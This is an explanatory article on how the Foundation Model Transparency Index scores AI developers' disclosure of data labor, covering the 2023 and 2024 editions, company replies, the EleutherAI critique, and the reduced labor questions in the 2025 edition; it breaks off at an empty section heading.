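# The Foundation Model Transparency Index on data labor disclosure by AI developers

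## What the index asks about data workers, and why

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard that academic researchers use to grade AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 2, that a company or group (the developer) trains on broad data and that many others adapt to their own uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) set out the 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, used in the first edition in October 2023. Seven of them cover data labor, the paid human work of creating, labeling, ranking or filtering the data that goes into a model. The second edition, in May 2024, kept all seven, and the third, in December 2025, has three labor questions.

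### The work and the vendors

Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can write fluently, but it follows requests poorly and will repeat violent and racist language from that text. Data workers, the people who do data labor, supply much of what developers need to fix these problems.

Some data workers write example answers to prompts, such as a request to explain a tax form to a teenager, and the developer trains the model to imitate thousands of these answers. Others rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The developer trains a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not always require many workers. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape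 an outcome* (2023) reports that OpenAI found the 40 labelers for one important study through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company.

Labeling toxic text is harsher work. To filter out hate speech or sexual abuse, a developer trains software on passages that people have already read and labeled. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes one such filter. OpenAI built it into ChatGPT to catch toxic output before users saw it, and could also use it to clean the training data of later models.

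Developers commonly reach these workers through a vendor, an outside firm that recruits or manages them. One vendor, Sama, is a San Francisco company that employs labelers in Kenya, Uganda and India. On Remotasks, a platform that Scale AI operated, people signed up online, chose tasks and were paid for each one. Kenyan workers told CBS News that they sometimes were never paid, while the company said that it paid for all work done within its guidelines. Anthropic works with another vendor, Surge AI, and told AFP that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labelers. Much of the labeling takes place in east Africa, India and the Philippines, and some of it in refugee camps in Kenya and Lebanon, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ChatGPT content moderators decry toll of AI model training*.

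Developers hire data workers through vendors, which can make it unclear who is responsible for the workers. When Perrigo asked OpenAI about conditions at Sama, a spokesperson said Sama was in charge of pay and mental health support.

### How the issue became public

Perrigo's January 2023 TIME article did much to bring this work to public attention. He reported, based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four employees, that Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama gave a higher range for workers' pay, $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The Wall Street Journal also covered Kenyan contractors in 2023, in the article *Cleaning Up ChatGPT Takes Heavy Toll on Human Workers* and in a podcast with its reporter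 Karen Hao, *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT*.

Scholars had studied the subject earlier. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first edition's paper, credits Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, and separately Kate Crawford, with demonstrating the exploitation of AI's "ghost" workers, whom customers never see, on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. It also cites guidance on the responsible sourcing of "data enrichment" services, another name for data labor, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organizations that includes OpenAI. Sama presents itself as an ethical supplier, but when Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) visited three of its centers in Kenya and Uganda for *The poverty of ethical AI*, they heard "alarming accounts of low wages".

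### How the index works

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models leads the index, with collaborators at MIT and Princeton. Rishi Bommasani led the first edition, and Percy Liang, the center's director, advised it. The team opened its launch post on AI Snake Oil, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers*, with questions that included who builds the datasets behind these systems and how much those people earn.

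The 100 indicators fall into three domains. Thirty-two are "upstream" and cover the ingredients of a model, such as data, labor and computing power. Thirty-three cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. The remaining 35 are "downstream" and cover release and use. Within the domains, the authors group indicators by subject into subdomains. The data labor subdomain has seven indicators.

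A developer scores one point or zero on each indicator, and its total score is the sum of those points, so all indicators weigh the same. Disclosing what data workers are paid earns a developer as much as stating whether its model accepts text or images.

For the first edition, Bommasani and colleagues considered only information that developers themselves had made public by 15 September 2023, and only practices that applied to each company's flagship model. To earn a point, a developer had to state the information explicitly in its documentation or point explicitly to where it could be found. Two researchers independently scored every item as one or zero, using definitions that the team had written to be narrow. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 pairs of indicator and developer, and settled the other 148 by discussion. Because two people scoring this way will often agree by chance, the team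 also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, at 0.67. That value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 55% of the items.

Each company then received its draft scores, with sources and reasons, and had two business weeks to contest them. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators and the standard for each point but asked developers to submit the information themselves.

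### The seven questions

Bommasani and colleagues justify the data labor indicators as a group by citing concern about labor practices, including "irresponsible or exploitative use of human labor". They add that information about data labor is critical to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They don't argue separately for each indicator. Each entry in their appendix has a question, a note on scoring and two references, and the argument for disclosure is in the references. Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources* reproduces these entries with the full titles of the cited works.

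The most basic question, *Use of human labor*, is which phases of data preparation involved people. The phases include collecting, annotating, cleaning and validating, and the question covers all data that the developer created or had others create for it. A developer earns the point by giving a "reasonable best-effort description". The references for this question are *The future of crowd work*, a 2013 paper by Kittur and colleagues, and *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Josh Dzieza's 2023 report for The Verge, whose subtitle includes the phrase "a vast tasker underclass". The question presumably comes first because nobody can ask about the conditions of a workforce without knowing that it exists.

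*Employment of data laborers* ("data laborer" is the index's term for a data worker) requires the developer to name the organization that directly employs the people in each phase. The developer need not describe the contract, the hours or whether the workers are staff or freelancers. The index cites the same two works for this indicator. The requirement addresses the vendor problem, since a journalist or labor inspector who knows the organization's name can at least start investigating it. Perrigo noted that OpenAI did not disclose the names of its outsourcing firms.

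For *geographic distribution of data laborers*, scorers look for a best-effort account of which countries the workers are in, again for each phase. The index does not require cities or headcounts. It cites Gray and Suri's book *Ghost Work* and the Wall Street Journal article on Kenya. Knowing the country also lets a reader compare pay with local wages. Perrigo, for example, could compare the Sama wages with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time, $1.52 an hour.

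The *wages* question is "Are the wages for people who perform data labor disclosed?" It also covers red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures, and a developer can earn the point by reporting that it does not pay its workers. The references are again Kittur and Dzieza. The scoring note ends mid-sentence, after "For all data that is created by or on behalf of the developer," in both the 2023 paper and the journal version. It does not specify whether a developer should give an average, a range or a minimum, or whether the hourly rate it pays a vendor would count. At Sama, the vendor's rate was six to nine times what workers took home. The wording of the question favors the worker's figure, but a scorer would have to infer that. The index is more specific about computing power, which developers must report in suitable units and to one significant figure.

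*Instructions for creating data* is the question most closely tied to the finished model's behavior, because the model learns to produce what workers are taught to prefer. A developer earns the point by making a reasonable attempt to publish the instructions for most phases in which people worked. The index cites Kittur and a 2021 paper by Sambasivan and colleagues, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. Instructions also matter to the workers. Perrigo describes a Sama employee who asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and he saw no answer in the documents he reviewed.

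Under *labor protections*, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of procedures that reduce the harm to workers' mental health from violent material, and cites Crawford's *Atlas of AI* and *Ghost Work*. A developer earns the point by describing its protections, admitting that it has none, or reporting that it uses no data workers. The scorers rely on the developer's own documentation and do not check it against the workers' experience. At Sama, all four employees whom Perrigo interviewed called the counseling rare and unhelpful, while the company replied that licensed therapists were available at any time.

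*Third party partners* fits the group loosely because it covers every outside party that took part in developing the model, which the note says goes beyond data labor. A cloud provider or a partner university could count. A developer that reports having built the model alone also earns the point. The references are again Crawford and Gray and Suri, so the authors evidently had vendors in mind, but a company can earn the point without disclosing anything about data workers.

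### When a developer uses no data workers

Of the seven notes, only the one on labor protections mentions developers without data workers. The wages note covers unpaid work, which fits projects that rely on volunteers. The appendix has no specific provision for developers without data workers under use of human labor, employment, geography or instructions.

Scorers then fall back on a general rule in the body of the 2023 paper. If a developer explicitly states that it does not do the thing in question, Bommasani and colleagues "generally award a point" (a not-applicable point). A developer that says nothing gets no point, and the word "generally" leaves scorers some discretion. In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues called such statements "exceedingly rare", so the rule had little effect. But a developer could earn up to six of the seven points with one sentence in a model's documentation saying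 that no data workers took part, and a second sentence saying that no outside party helped to build the model would earn the last.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer publishes a report stating that workers wrote example answers for its new model and ranked the model's outputs, that a named vendor employed all of them, and that they all live in the Philippines. The report contains nothing on the workers' pay, protections or instructions, and it mentions no other outside party.

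| Indicator | What the developer has published | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Use of human labor | Workers wrote answers and ranked outputs | 1 |
| Employment of data laborers | The vendor's name | 1 |
| Geographic distribution | The country | 1 |
| Wages | Nothing | 0 |
| Instructions for creating data | Nothing | 0 |
| Labor protections | Nothing | 0 |
| Third party partners | The vendor's name, but no word on other partners | 0, arguably 1 |

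The developer gets three points out of seven, or 43%. Two scorers might disagree on the last row because the vendor is certainly a third party, but the report does not make clear whether it was the only one. A sentence clarifying this would secure a fourth point.

If the developer also discloses that the workers earn $1.50 an hour and receive no counseling, it gains the points for wages and labor protections. Its score rises from three to five, although nothing has changed for the workers. This is intentional. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani explained that a company that admits to paying less than a living wage still earns the point, because the index rates disclosure, and deciding what needs to change is up to regulators and lawmakers.

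## October 2023: the first scores, the companies' replies and the critics

In the first edition, the team gave developers a combined 12 of the 70 points available for data labor. Six of the 12 went to one model that volunteers had helped to build.

### The scores

The team chose ten established companies for their influence and variety, and scored one flagship model from each. It left out East Asian developers, which often published too little to assess. Bommasani and colleagues gathered the evidence themselves and used only public sources so that anyone could reproduce the results. They acknowledge that a company's clients, or a government, may know more.

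The average total was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 and Amazon last with 12. The ranking on labor looks different, as the indicator-level scores in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* show:

| Developer and model | Labor points (of 7) | Labor score | Labor indicators met | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, BLOOMZ | 6 | 86% | All except labor protections | 53 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2 | 29% | Use of human labor, instructions | 54 |
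| Anthropic, Claude 2 | 2 | 29% | Wages, instructions | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 1 | 14% | Labor protections | 48 |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 | 1 | 14% | Third party partners | 47 |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 0 | 0% | None | 40 |
| Cohere, Command | 0 | 0% | None | 34 |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 0 | 0% | None | 25 |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | 0 | 0% | None | 21 |
| Amazon, Titan Text | 0 | 0% | None | 12 |

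The average labor score was 17%. Three developers met the indicator on instructions, the most for any labor indicator. Two developers met each of the indicators on use of human labor, wages and third-party partners. Only one met the indicator on labor protections, and only BLOOMZ met the indicators on who employs the workers and which countries they are in.

Two developers, Hugging Face and Anthropic, earned the point for disclosing wages. If Hugging Face's BLOOMZ is excluded as a volunteer project, Anthropic was the only one of the other nine developers to earn it.

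The combinations of points were also odd. Anthropic earned points for disclosing wages and instructions but none for explaining which phases of its data work involved people. OpenAI's only point was for labor protections, in the same year that Perrigo reported on conditions at Sama. It earned no points for disclosing who employed the workers or in which country. Without that information, readers have little chance of checking whether the protections a company describes exist.

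A developer that disclosed some information but fell short of the threshold got a zero, the same score as one that disclosed nothing.

### Why BLOOMZ scored so high

BLOOMZ came out of BigScience, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face started and led from May 2021 to May 2022. The researchers derived it from BLOOM, a multilingual model they built to widen access to this technology. Bommasani and colleagues attribute BLOOMZ's unusual labor score to the volunteers who provided data.

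Several of the labor questions, especially the one on wages, are easier to answer when the workers are volunteers, and a research collaboration has less reason than a company to hide who took part. BLOOMZ's 86% therefore reflects real openness, but about work quite unlike the labeling in Nairobi that had prompted much of the concern. Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the index, had also taken part in BigScience, which they declared in the paper.

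BLOOMZ also weakens one of the team's main arguments as it applies to labor. Of the 100 indicators, 82 were met by at least one developer, and the team infers that competitors could disclose the same information without serious damage to their business. But BLOOMZ was the only precedent for disclosing the employer and location of data workers, and a volunteer project is weak evidence of how such disclosure would affect a company that buys labeling from vendors.

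### Whether companies disclosed least on labor

People often summarize the first edition as showing that companies disclosed less about labor than about anything else, and the team's own wording encourages this. In the paper, the team describes data labor as the least transparent of the upstream subdomains and urges policymakers to prioritize labor and downstream impact because these scored lowest. The team is more careful on its results page, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), where it groups data, labor and compute as "blind spots".

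The published scores can be compared directly. "Compute" covers the hardware and energy that went into a model, and "impact" covers who uses it, in which industries and countries, and what redress they have. "Inference" has two questions, on the time and computing power the finished model needs to produce an answer. The last column gives each average for the nine developers other than Hugging Face.

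| Subdomain | Indicators | Points awarded | Average | Average without BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 2 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 6% |
| Impact | 7 | 8 of 70 | 11% | 11% |
| Data labor | 7 | 12 of 70 | 17% | 10% |
| Compute | 7 | 12 of 70 | 17% | 17% |
| Data | 10 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 16% |

Data labor tied with compute for third-lowest of the 23 subdomains. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" calls impact the least transparent subdomain, which is true among the larger ones, but inference scored lower.

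Without BLOOMZ, though, the common summary looks much more accurate. Labor falls below impact, with six points against seven, and becomes the lowest of the larger subdomains, while compute's score hardly changes. The one-point gap means little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about 15% of all items. A fair reading is that labor was near the bottom overall, and that developers other than Hugging Face disclosed about as little on it as on any large subject the index covered.

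### How the companies replied

All ten companies responded to their draft scores, and several also scheduled calls. All but Google and AI21 Labs contested some of their scores. Those eight challenged an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. Bommasani and colleagues report that the challenges often revealed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, so the team tightened its definitions and explanations.

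The team had promised to keep this correspondence private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company disputed a labor score. It also encouraged companies to publish their own responses.

Companies' stated reasons for secrecy mostly concern models and training data. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an interview that OpenAI's chief scientist gave to The Verge, write that the company's two main reasons were competition and safety. The risk of lawsuits is a third likely reason. Copyright holders were already suing over training data in 2023, and Bommasani and colleagues suspect that closed developers, which do not let others download their models, saw legal risk in describing their data.

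These reasons apply unevenly to labor. Publishing an hourly wage seems unlikely to help anyone misuse a model. Competition is a better reason to keep labeling instructions secret, because they shape how the model behaves, and perhaps to keep a vendor's name secret, because a rival could hire the same firm. Yet more developers disclosed their instructions than any other labor item. The legal worry in 2023 was mainly about copyright, although a company might reasonably expect publishing low wages to cause other trouble.

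The authors' simpler explanation for some of the silence is that certain companies had never considered whether to disclose this information. That may be true of a young startup, but it is less convincing for OpenAI, which had answered Perrigo's questions about Sama in January. Where a company has a genuine commercial secret, the authors suggest that it could still give the information to regulators, or to independent auditors under a non-disclosure agreement.

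### The EleutherAI critique

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), the main published criticism, came out on 26 October 2023, a week after the paper. Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published it on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source AI models. Lambert (2023) also published it in his newsletter, Interconnects, and the two copies now differ in places. The critics disclose that they worked on BLOOMZ, their main example, or belong to institutions that did.

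The critics mainly object that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Machine learning researchers usually call a project transparent if it releases the model, the data and the evaluation methods, so that others can test the developer's claims. By the count in EleutherAI's copy, releasing the model and its training data earns only three of the 100 points. GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and for basic facts about the model, although the critics say OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantive about how it built the system.

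This is a serious objection to the total score, but it is much weaker for labor, because written documentation is almost the only way a company can disclose its labor practices. Stability AI released both Stable Diffusion 2 and its training data, and its only labor point was for naming partners. People who download such a model still can't learn from it whether a vendor supplied labelers or what those labelers earned.

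The critics also argue that the index is poorly suited to non-commercial projects. They say Hugging Face cannot know how many people use a model they have downloaded, and that monitoring them would breach their trust. They count more than ten questions that make no sense for a model like BLOOMZ. They also object that the index assessed BLOOMZ instead of BLOOM, which they consider the project's real flagship, and that it described BLOOMZ as a Hugging Face model when only four of its paper's 19 authors worked there.

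In Lambert's copy, the critics write that the questions on wages and location assume a large contractor workforce, whereas a small group of named individuals did the data work for BLOOMZ. They argue that making those people reveal their salaries or whereabouts "would be wrong", and say the index docked BLOOMZ points on both questions. In fact, BLOOMZ received both points in the October 2023 paper. EleutherAI's copy no longer contains the passage, though a later sentence still refers to it.

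The privacy concern is reasonable. A team of three salaried researchers who labeled their own data, for example, would have to reveal their pay to earn the wages point. But the location question requires only countries, and volunteers can satisfy the wages question by reporting that they worked unpaid.

The critics also allege that the scorers missed information in BLOOMZ's research paper, including who owned the team's computers. They rescored the model at 85% in the EleutherAI copy and 87% in Lambert's, against 53 in the index. Almost none of that difference can come from labor, where BLOOMZ had only one point left to gain. But if the critics are right about the computers, the comparison above would change, because compute would have had 13 points to labor's 12, and labor alone would have been third from the bottom.

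The critics also complain that the team did not report how far scores moved after companies objected. The October paper does give the averages, but not the changes for each company.

The critics call the index "a mostly pay-to-win game". They expect large companies to hire staff to write a document for every item on the list, without changing what they do, while small teams fall behind. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

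The 2023 labor scores don't fit this prediction well. Google and Amazon, which could easily have afforded the staff, got no labor points. Answering the questions also takes little writing. A company that hires a vendor already knows the vendor's name and can probably find out which country the work is done in, although it might have to ask what the workers earn.

An easier form of gaming is more worrying for the data labor indicators. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" states that developers receive points "if they explicitly disclose that they do not share information" about an indicator. Read literally, this rule would let a company earn the wages point by announcing that it keeps wages secret. The paper lists such statements among the ways a developer could game the index.

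### The authors' answers

Bommasani and colleagues wrote to the critics, and EleutherAI's revised copy quotes part of their reply. On openness, they said that releasing a model helps a developer on six indicators, including those on outside access and version history. The critics responded that OpenAI had earned five of the six for GPT-4 without releasing it. In the journal version of the paper, published in February 2025, Bommasani and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that the release of models, data and code "may be significantly underweighted".

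The journal version also has a new paragraph on "uneven costs", which comes close to conceding the pay-to-win charge. In it, the authors write that companies with larger legal teams, or more staff who write documentation, are likely to do better, and that readers should be careful about holding the results against particular companies. They did not adopt the critics' rescoring, and BLOOMZ still has 53 points in total and six for labor. According to Lambert, who is the only source for this, Longpre privately admitted flaws in the method and said that the team preferred to do something about transparency despite them.

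The critics accuse Bommasani and colleagues of listing the dangers of transparency scores and then ignoring them. One danger the paper lists is that some people may push for disclosure rules as a substitute for rules that would force companies to raise data workers' pay. Bommasani and colleagues still think disclosure may be the better requirement for many of their indicators at this early stage, because stricter rules could do disproportionate harm to small and open developers. The critics answer that a scorecard makes it easier to substitute disclosure for stricter rules, because it lists what companies should publish without requiring them to change their practices.

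The two sides also disagree about whether developers should lose points for not stating that they avoid a practice. The authors told the critics that they would give a point to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalize researchers for not denying in advance everything that someone might later criticize, when the truth was obvious. Their objection is reasonable for user data when the model is downloadable. Data labor is different, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer paid people to label its data, so a statement that it did not is informative. Several companies made such statements in the next edition, which helped raise the average labor score to 50%, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

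## May 2024: companies write their own reports, and several say they use no data workers

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, kept the 2023 questions and scoring standards, but each company now submitted a transparency report with an entry for every indicator. Companies could include information they had never published.

The researchers changed the method for practical reasons. A search of the internet can miss documents, and those it finds often address an indicator only indirectly, which makes scoring more subjective. Searching was also a lot of work. But the new method has a drawback. In 2023 the scorers sometimes found information that satisfied an indicator even though the company didn't think it did. In 2024 they took each report at face value, so a company that left something out got a zero for that indicator.

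The team contacted the leadership of 19 companies, and 14 agreed to take part. Two researchers again scored every item and agreed on 85.3%, almost the same rate as before. The companies then contested their scores over several weeks of emails and video calls, sometimes disclosing more information to gain a point. They approved the final text of their reports before publication.

The average total score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100. Companies gave new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Some of the new information did not meet the standard for a point.

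### The labor scores

The average labor score was 50%, up from 17% in 2023. Only the compute score rose by more. Across the seven labor indicators, the 14 developers earned 49 of the 98 available points.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the rise to three developers that they say use no data labor from outside their own organizations: Microsoft, the French startup Mistral, and BigCode, an open research collaboration supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Without those three, the average falls to 36%, which would be the sixth-lowest of the 23 subdomains. That average corresponds to 28 of 77 possible points for the other 11 developers. The three earned the remaining 21 points awarded, so each must have received all seven available to it.

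The paper and the company reports also settle, or nearly settle, the labor scores of three other developers:

| Developer and model | Labor points (of 7) | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Phi-2 | 7 | A statement that no people worked on the data |
| Mistral, Mistral 7B | 7 | No outside data labor, according to the paper |
| BigCode, StarCoder | 7 | The same, although another account mentions outside workers |
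| IBM, Granite | 3 | Some human work, IBM as employer, no third parties |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 1 | Labor protections, unchanged since 2023 |
| Adept, Fuyu-8B | 0 or 1 | One point in the whole upstream domain |
| The other eight together | 23 or 24 | About three points each |

At least three developers therefore met every labor indicator, whereas in 2023 only one had named the workers' employer and only one had given their location. At least five now met the indicators on employment and on labor protections. Disclosure of pay remained weak, and Stability AI was the only developer that said it used outside data workers and disclosed what it paid them.

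In the paper, developers that release their models for download scored much higher on data labor than the rest. That gap may have little to do with openness about a paid workforce, because three of the six open developers are Microsoft, Mistral and BigCode, which received those full marks.

### Points for describing workers, and points for having none

Microsoft earned its not-applicable points with one-sentence answers. In Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft*, the published report on Phi-2, the company answered six of the seven labor questions with "No human labor is involved." For the seventh, on partners, it wrote that no third parties were involved. The scorers gave it all seven points, more than BLOOMZ had earned for labor in 2023, and marked all seven entries as new disclosures.

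Microsoft's statement is plausible, at least for the kind of work that usually causes concern. Phi-2 is a small model, and Microsoft reported training it in a single stage to predict the next word, without a later round of human feedback. Its data came from public datasets and software-generated (synthetic) text. But the statement is broad, because the labor questions also cover tasks such as data cleaning and red teaming. If another model generated the synthetic text, people may have labeled data for that model, and they would not appear in Microsoft's answers.

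IBM described some human work and scored much lower. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company earned the point for use of human labor by citing a passage in its technical report about "humans creating keyword lists to improve fairness". It earned the employment point because IBM itself curated the data. Its third point resembled Microsoft's points, because IBM earned it by stating that no third parties took part. The entries for location, wages, instructions and protections were all "Not disclosed" and scored zero. IBM earned full labor marks in 2025.

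Aleph Alpha, a German company, gave more useful answers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it disclosed for the first time that it directly employed all of its data workers, and that they worked in Germany and were protected by German law. A reader can look up that law and the German minimum wage. Other companies gave details that received no points, such as general remarks on their instructions to annotators or assurances that pay exceeded the local minimum wage. The lack of points for those assurances suggests that the scorers read the unfinished note on wages as requiring more than a promise to pay above the legal minimum.

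Aleph Alpha's answers also expose a problem with how the paper groups companies. Aleph Alpha employs all its data workers, so it uses no outside data labor, yet the paper does not list it with Microsoft, Mistral and BigCode. Using no outside workers is different from using no workers, because a company with in-house annotators still has wages, instructions and protections to disclose. Only a company with no annotators can reasonably answer every question with one sentence.

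Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024) covers StarCoder, a model trained on code in 86 programming languages. Such code can contain names, passwords and other personal information, and BigCode needed labeled examples to train software to remove it. An article on the OECD's website reports that BigCode hired crowd workers for this through Toloka, an online labeling platform. BigCode had considered annotation services with salaried staff, but found that most providers would not offer enough transparency or guarantees about workers' pay.

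That account is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that BigCode used no outside data labor. If anything, it also reflects well on BigCode, because a developer that chose its vendor partly on pay would have had plenty to report. If BigCode earned its points by describing the Toloka workers, it belongs with the developers that disclosed actual labor practices. The average excluding developers for which the indicators were not applicable would then be 42%, or 35 of 84 points, and Stability AI would not be the only developer that used outside workers and disclosed their pay.

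The mix of the two kinds of point explains why the 2024 results seem contradictory. The 14 companies provided 233 pieces of new information, more of them about labor than about any other major subject. Prithvi Iyer's summary for Tech Policy Press, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also picked out labor and compute as areas where many developers disclosed something new. Yet the paper's abstract lists data labor among the areas of "sustained" and "systemic" opacity, meaning that the opacity persisted across both editions and affected most or all developers.

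Both statements are accurate. Much of the new labor information came from companies reporting that they used no data workers, and the other developers still disclosed little. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers tended to answer the easier labor questions and skip the rest, as IBM did. The team was not entirely consistent, because Stanford CRFM's results page lists data, the effectiveness of safeguards, and downstream impact as persistently opaque areas but leaves out labor. Someone who read only that page, with its large overall gains, could easily conclude that the labor problem was being solved.

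Several companies asked the team to mark some indicators as "Not Applicable" because of their business models, but the scoring allowed only one or zero. A "Not Applicable" option would have suited the labor questions. Microsoft would have received that mark on wages instead of the same point that Stability AI earned by disclosing what it paid people.

### Whether the index caused the disclosures

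*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper on the third edition, credits the 2024 edition with leading companies to set up internal processes for the index and prepare standardized reports that disclosed new information.

Good evidence supports a narrow version of this claim. All 14 companies disclosed something new, and many entries, including Microsoft's on labor, list the index as their only source. During the process, AI21 Labs released its first model card, a document summarizing a model, for Jurassic-2. AI21's total rose by 50 points from 2023, when the team scored the same model. It is hard to believe that companies would have disclosed all of this within six months if nobody had asked.

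But OpenAI's total score rose by one point from 2023, on the same questions about the same model. Its only new disclosure was about detecting machine-generated content. The index seems to be a good way to collect information from willing companies, but a much less effective way to get others to disclose more.

A broader claim would be that publishing the 2023 scores pushed companies to become more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index takes a test for this claim from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini's study of an earlier audit of face recognition systems. The three systems named in that audit had become much less biased a year later, while two systems audited for the first time were about as biased as the original three had been a year earlier, which suggests that the first audit prompted the improvement.

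In the 2024 index, the six developers that were new to it averaged 57.5, about one point below the eight that had taken part before. If being scored in 2023 had made companies more open, the returning developers should have been well ahead. The newcomers could have studied the 2023 results too, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the earlier scoring. A simpler explanation is that companies became more open mainly because the index asked them for a report, a request that both new and returning developers received.

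Self-selection also makes the 2023 and 2024 labor averages harder to compare. Five of the 19 companies contacted (01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI) did not submit reports. Those that did presumably had more to disclose or were more willing to disclose it. Cohere and Inflection had both scored zero on labor in 2023, and removing them raises that year's average from 17% to 21% without any new disclosure.

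The companies also chose which model to submit. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a flagship, judged by the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society, but they acknowledge that they could not verify the choice and that a developer might pick its most transparent model. Microsoft submitted Phi-2, which it trained on 96 chips for 14 days. IBM used about 17 times as many chip-hours, on the same general type of chip, for Granite. Nothing indicates that Microsoft chose Phi-2 for its labor score, but the choice mattered, because Microsoft's seven points apply only to Phi-2 and a company can have a large labeling operation for one model and none for another.

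Some developers told the team they took part because customers had asked about transparency. Governments were also pressing for disclosure, through the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments and the EU's AI Act. The team concedes that it is "notoriously difficult" to establish why companies change, and says only that the index "likely contributes". The team cites Kogen (2022), who studied an older ranking, the Ranking Digital Rights Index, using internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Researchers could do a similar study of this index and ask companies why they answered some labor questions and not others.

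Excluding developers that reported using no outside data labor, the average score was 36%, well above the 10% that commercial developers scored in 2023. Some of that improvement is probably real, but it is hard to say how much because the companies, the models and the way of collecting evidence also changed.

### Statements and working conditions

The scorers checked some of the companies' claims. Microsoft claimed that the license files for Phi-2's web data were available on Hugging Face, and the scorers gave it no point because they could not find the information there. They also rejected Microsoft's answer that the question on personal information did not apply. They accepted its word on labor, and the published entries include no reason for the scores. The scorers had little way to check the labor claims, because payrolls are not online as a dataset's license may be.

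The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, raised a related doubt about Aleph Alpha, one of the three highest scorers in 2024. Its researchers report that they considered rating the company's Luminous model but could not find it, and they presume that the Stanford team relied on the company's documentation. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the Stanford team classed Luminous as a closed model whose weights went only to some customers. But it applies more strongly to labor, because outsiders have only the company's documentation to rely on.

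Even if a labor report is accurate, someone still has to judge whether the conditions it describes are acceptable. Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, directly rates labor platforms, including some used for data work, on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation, using workers' own accounts as well as evidence from the companies. A developer could earn the index's wages point by disclosing wages below the legal minimum, but disclosing such wages would not meet Fairwork's standard for fair pay.

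Fairwork rates the platforms that organize the work, though, while the Stanford index rates the developers that pay for it. A platform's rating doesn't show which models its workers helped build. If a developer names its vendor, readers can look for a Fairwork rating or other independent evidence about that vendor.

This is Bommasani and colleagues' most persuasive argument for scoring disclosure. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, they call transparency "a vital precondition for public accountability", but they do not claim that it is enough. In the 2024 paper, they repeat their earlier warning that organizations often keep bad practices after disclosing them unless the public or the government applies pressure.

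Calling disclosure a "precondition" is still a little strong for labor, because the public learned about Sama workers' pay from employees who talked to Perrigo, not from OpenAI. Disclosure would make such investigations easier and less dependent on workers willing to take risks, but only if it contains something to investigate. A labor inspector could start from the employer, country and body of law in Aleph Alpha's answers. Microsoft says it uses no data workers, so an investigator would first have to find one to test its answer.

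## December 2025 to December 2026: three labor questions instead of seven

Of the 100 indicators in the third edition of the index, released in December 2025, only nine were unchanged and 55 were entirely new. Data labor no longer has its own subdomain. It now has three of the 12 indicators in the data acquisition subdomain, which also covers web crawling, licensed data, data from a company's own users, and synthetic data. The maximum score for data labor fell from seven points to three.

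*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* calls data labor "an established area of advocacy on human rights" and cites research on Syrian refugees in Lebanon who annotate data, but it doesn't explain why it asks fewer questions about the subject. It says the team rewrote the indicators as a whole because some rewarded disclosures of little use and because companies had disclosed nothing on several topics. After talking to companies, the team decided to ask only about the five largest sources of each kind of data. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the EleutherAI critique of the first edition, is one of three people the team thanks for reviewing the new indicators.

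### What earns a point now

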